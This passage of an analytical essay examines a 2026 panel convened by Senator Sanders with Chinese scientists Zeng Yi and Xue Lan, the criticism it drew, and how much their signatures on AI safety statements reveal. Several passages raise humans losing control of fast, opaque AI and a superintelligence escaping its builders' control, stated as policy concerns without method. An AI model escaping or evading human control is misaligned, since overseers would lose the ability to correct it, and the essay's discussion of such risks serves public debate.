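Zeng therefore probably signed the 2025 text and left a comment with his signature, though his name in the full list would be better proof. He also seems to include Xue among the statement's supporters in the same sentence, but the wording is too garbled to show that Xue signed.

Zeng said people could lose control by handing decisions to AI, or by failing to notice when they needed to step in because the system worked too fast or its behaviour was too hard to interpret. He also argued that "100% safe AI" may be impossible to prove mathematically, citing Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing, who showed that some questions in formal mathematics have no general method of solution. This goes a little too far, because engineers can still prove particular things about particular programs, even though Turing's work implies that no single procedure can check every possible program. Zeng's practical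 conclusion, that developers should maximise safety before moving to more powerful systems, doesn't depend on the mathematics.

Zeng also described AI as a mirror. His institute in Beijing had identified 94 classes of safety threat, and he said each had a counterpart in human behaviour, which models learn from human data. He disagreed with Krueger, who expected a superintelligence to displace people as people have displaced other species. Zeng thought humans could still become kinder and teach AI to be "super altruistic".

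Xue spoke mostly about governments. He called international efforts fragmented and said it was inaccurate to speak of an AI race between the United States and China, because companies everywhere were competing to build the best model that was also safe. He accepted that the two countries were rivals and proposed "safe zones" in which their scientists could develop safety standards and technology together. Neither he nor Zeng asked American laboratories to stop while Chinese ones continued.

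### The critics and the replies

Much of the criticism came before anyone on the panel had spoken. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*. Bessent said the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard.

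Fox News called Zeng and Xue "Chinese Ministry of Science-linked officials" because both sit on an expert committee under that ministry. It quoted Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, who thought Americans should discuss AI's effects on children and jobs, but not with "foreign adversaries". Representative Pat Harrigan noted that Beijing had just blocked Meta's purchase of the AI start-up Manus. He argued that China was locking down its own AI companies while Sanders offered it a say in American policy.

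Others attacked Sanders personally. Rick Crawford, who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, called him a threat to national security and brought up his visit to the Soviet Union, as Crooks and Liars (2026) reported.

The most substantial objection was about enforcement. Butler, in *Bernie the Dupe*, a newsletter column for WSJ Opinion, argued that the Soviet Union had often broken its arms agreements and that only credible American force had made it comply. He also cited the Chinese government's use of technology to repress minorities and monitor everyone else. That criticism went unanswered because nobody on the panel asked the Chinese speakers about surveillance.

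The newsletter The Dossier took Das's suspicion further in *Bernie's Beijing Panel and the Horseshoe AI Doomers*, which called Zeng and Xue "state-aligned figures" and argued that only China would benefit from an American slowdown.

Before the event, Sanders replied to two critics, Bessent and the investor Marc Andreessen. He told reporters that if Trump could sit down with Xi, leading scientists from the two countries could sit down together, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). This answers the complaint about talking to Chinese experts at all, but not Butler's doubt that China would keep its promises.

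Tegmark addressed that doubt during the discussion. He said Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had not needed deep trust to cooperate on nuclear weapons, because each knew the other also wanted to avoid a nuclear war. In his view, governments that understood superintelligence would have the same reason to hold back, because whoever built it first would be the first to lose control of it.

The comparison is only partly convincing. It works if both governments are sure that a superintelligence would escape their control. A government that thought it had a fair chance of keeping control might see a decisive advantage in building one first, and would have a reason to cheat. Butler's point about enforcement therefore stands, but it is as much an argument for strict verification as against talking.

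The Washington Post also published a critical editorial. Pekingnology quotes the newspaper as writing that Zeng and Xue had "made the case for involving the United Nations to create guardrails". Zeng has often made that case elsewhere, but in the transcript he only mentions his earlier UN briefing, and Xue lists UN efforts among those that have not worked well enough.

Some advocates of AI safety also disagreed with Sanders's approach. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Axios that the US government had to talk to China "from a position of strength" (*Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China*, 2026).

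Sanders continued to cite the panel. *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, released by his Senate office on 11 May, asked Trump and Xi to let leading scientists share technical information and develop red lines for dangerous AI behaviour. On 3 September he announced a bill to permanently ban superintelligence and renewed his demand for a pause on advanced AI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). His ban is stricter than the prohibition in the superintelligence statement, which could be lifted.

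### Did signing cost anything?

A signature is good evidence of concern only if an unconcerned person would have been much less likely to sign. If, to use invented figures, a worried scientist in Zeng's position had a 60% chance of signing and an opportunist a 30% chance, his signature would only double the odds that he was worried. A signature is weaker evidence when signing is easy, because opportunists may sign too.

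Zeng suffered no known penalty at home for signing the two texts in 2023, and neither would have burdened Chinese developers much, so one could not tell from his signatures whether he would accept a limit that did.

The ease of signing also counts against the theory of a Chinese plot. If signatures were useful to Beijing, the government could have arranged for hundreds of professors to sign, but only a handful are known to have done so. An individual could still have signed for selfish reasons, but there is no evidence of an organised campaign.

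His later remarks are better evidence, because the slight slowdown he asked for in People's Daily in January 2026 could have held back Chinese companies too.

### Were the warnings meant for foreigners?

Logogram argues that Chinese experts' warnings are probably not meant to deceive foreigners. Most of the remarks quoted in the essay are in Chinese, many come from speeches to exclusively Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted them in English. They would have been very inefficient as foreign propaganda, since they mainly influenced opinion in China.

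That argument does not apply to a signature on an English-language letter from an American organisation, because such a signature is public, easy for foreigners to find and partly meant for them. In addition, Logogram's essay is about Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo, and does not discuss Zeng.

The argument does apply to what signers have said at home. Huang, who signed the pause letter, wrote in 2015 about machines that might surpass the human brain. Though mostly hopeful, he said he did not know whether they would be "angels or devils". He cannot have been trying to slow down GPT-4, which came out eight years later. Zeng defended the pause in Wenhui Daily, which has few foreign readers.

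Zeng sounded somewhat bolder in Washington, where he spoke of stopping superintelligence, than in People's Daily, where he spoke only of slowing down slightly. He may have adjusted his message to each audience, or the newspaper may have edited him. He also told the Americans that he was not against powerful AI, so the difference is one of emphasis.

Logogram suggests another motive: some experts may talk about safety to join an international class of farsighted thinkers. The author finds this more likely when someone's interest is recent and shallow. That description does not fit Zeng, whose interest predates the statements. Huang's case is less clear, because his institute, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has produced little safety research.

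### Does a state employee speak for the state?

Fox News had some basis for doubting Zeng's independence. It quotes someone it calls "Li", apparently Zeng Yi, telling TIME about being "highly involved in policymaking through national governance committees". A scientist with that role is unlikely to campaign openly against the leadership. But advising a government is different from deciding its policy, and Zeng signed the 2023 texts as an individual.

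Zeng's position may well differ from the Chinese government's. He wanted a slight slowdown, and the Foreign Ministry later rejected an American call for one, though perhaps mainly because of the chip controls attached to it. Both readings tend to ignore this possibility. The Dossier treats Zeng as a tool of Beijing, and MIRI places his signatures beside the words of China's leaders.

To learn what China would agree to, foreign negotiators need commitments from the government itself.

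### American restrictions on Chinese institutes

Zeng's institute is easy to confuse with the Academy's Shenyang Institute of Automation, which the United States has restricted. The US Commerce Department added the Shenyang institute to its Entity List in June 2022 because it had obtained or tried to obtain American items for military uses, according to George Mason University. American companies need a licence to export certain technology to the foreign organisations on that list. The Shenyang institute is in north-eastern China, according to its address on OpenSanctions, while Zeng's is in Beijing.

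The department lists the Academy's institutes separately. In May 2024 it added the Institute of Physics and the Shanghai Institute of Microsystem and Information Technology, among others (Federal Register, *Additions of Entities to the Entity List*, 2024). It is unconfirmed whether Zeng's institute is on the list.

The restrictions also cover organisations led by other signers. The department added Zhipu to the list in January 2025 and Huang's academy that March, citing military concerns in both cases. Zhipu's chief executive probably signed the superintelligence statement. The list governs exports, so it would not prevent a scientist at a listed institute from signing an open letter or joining a video call with a senator.
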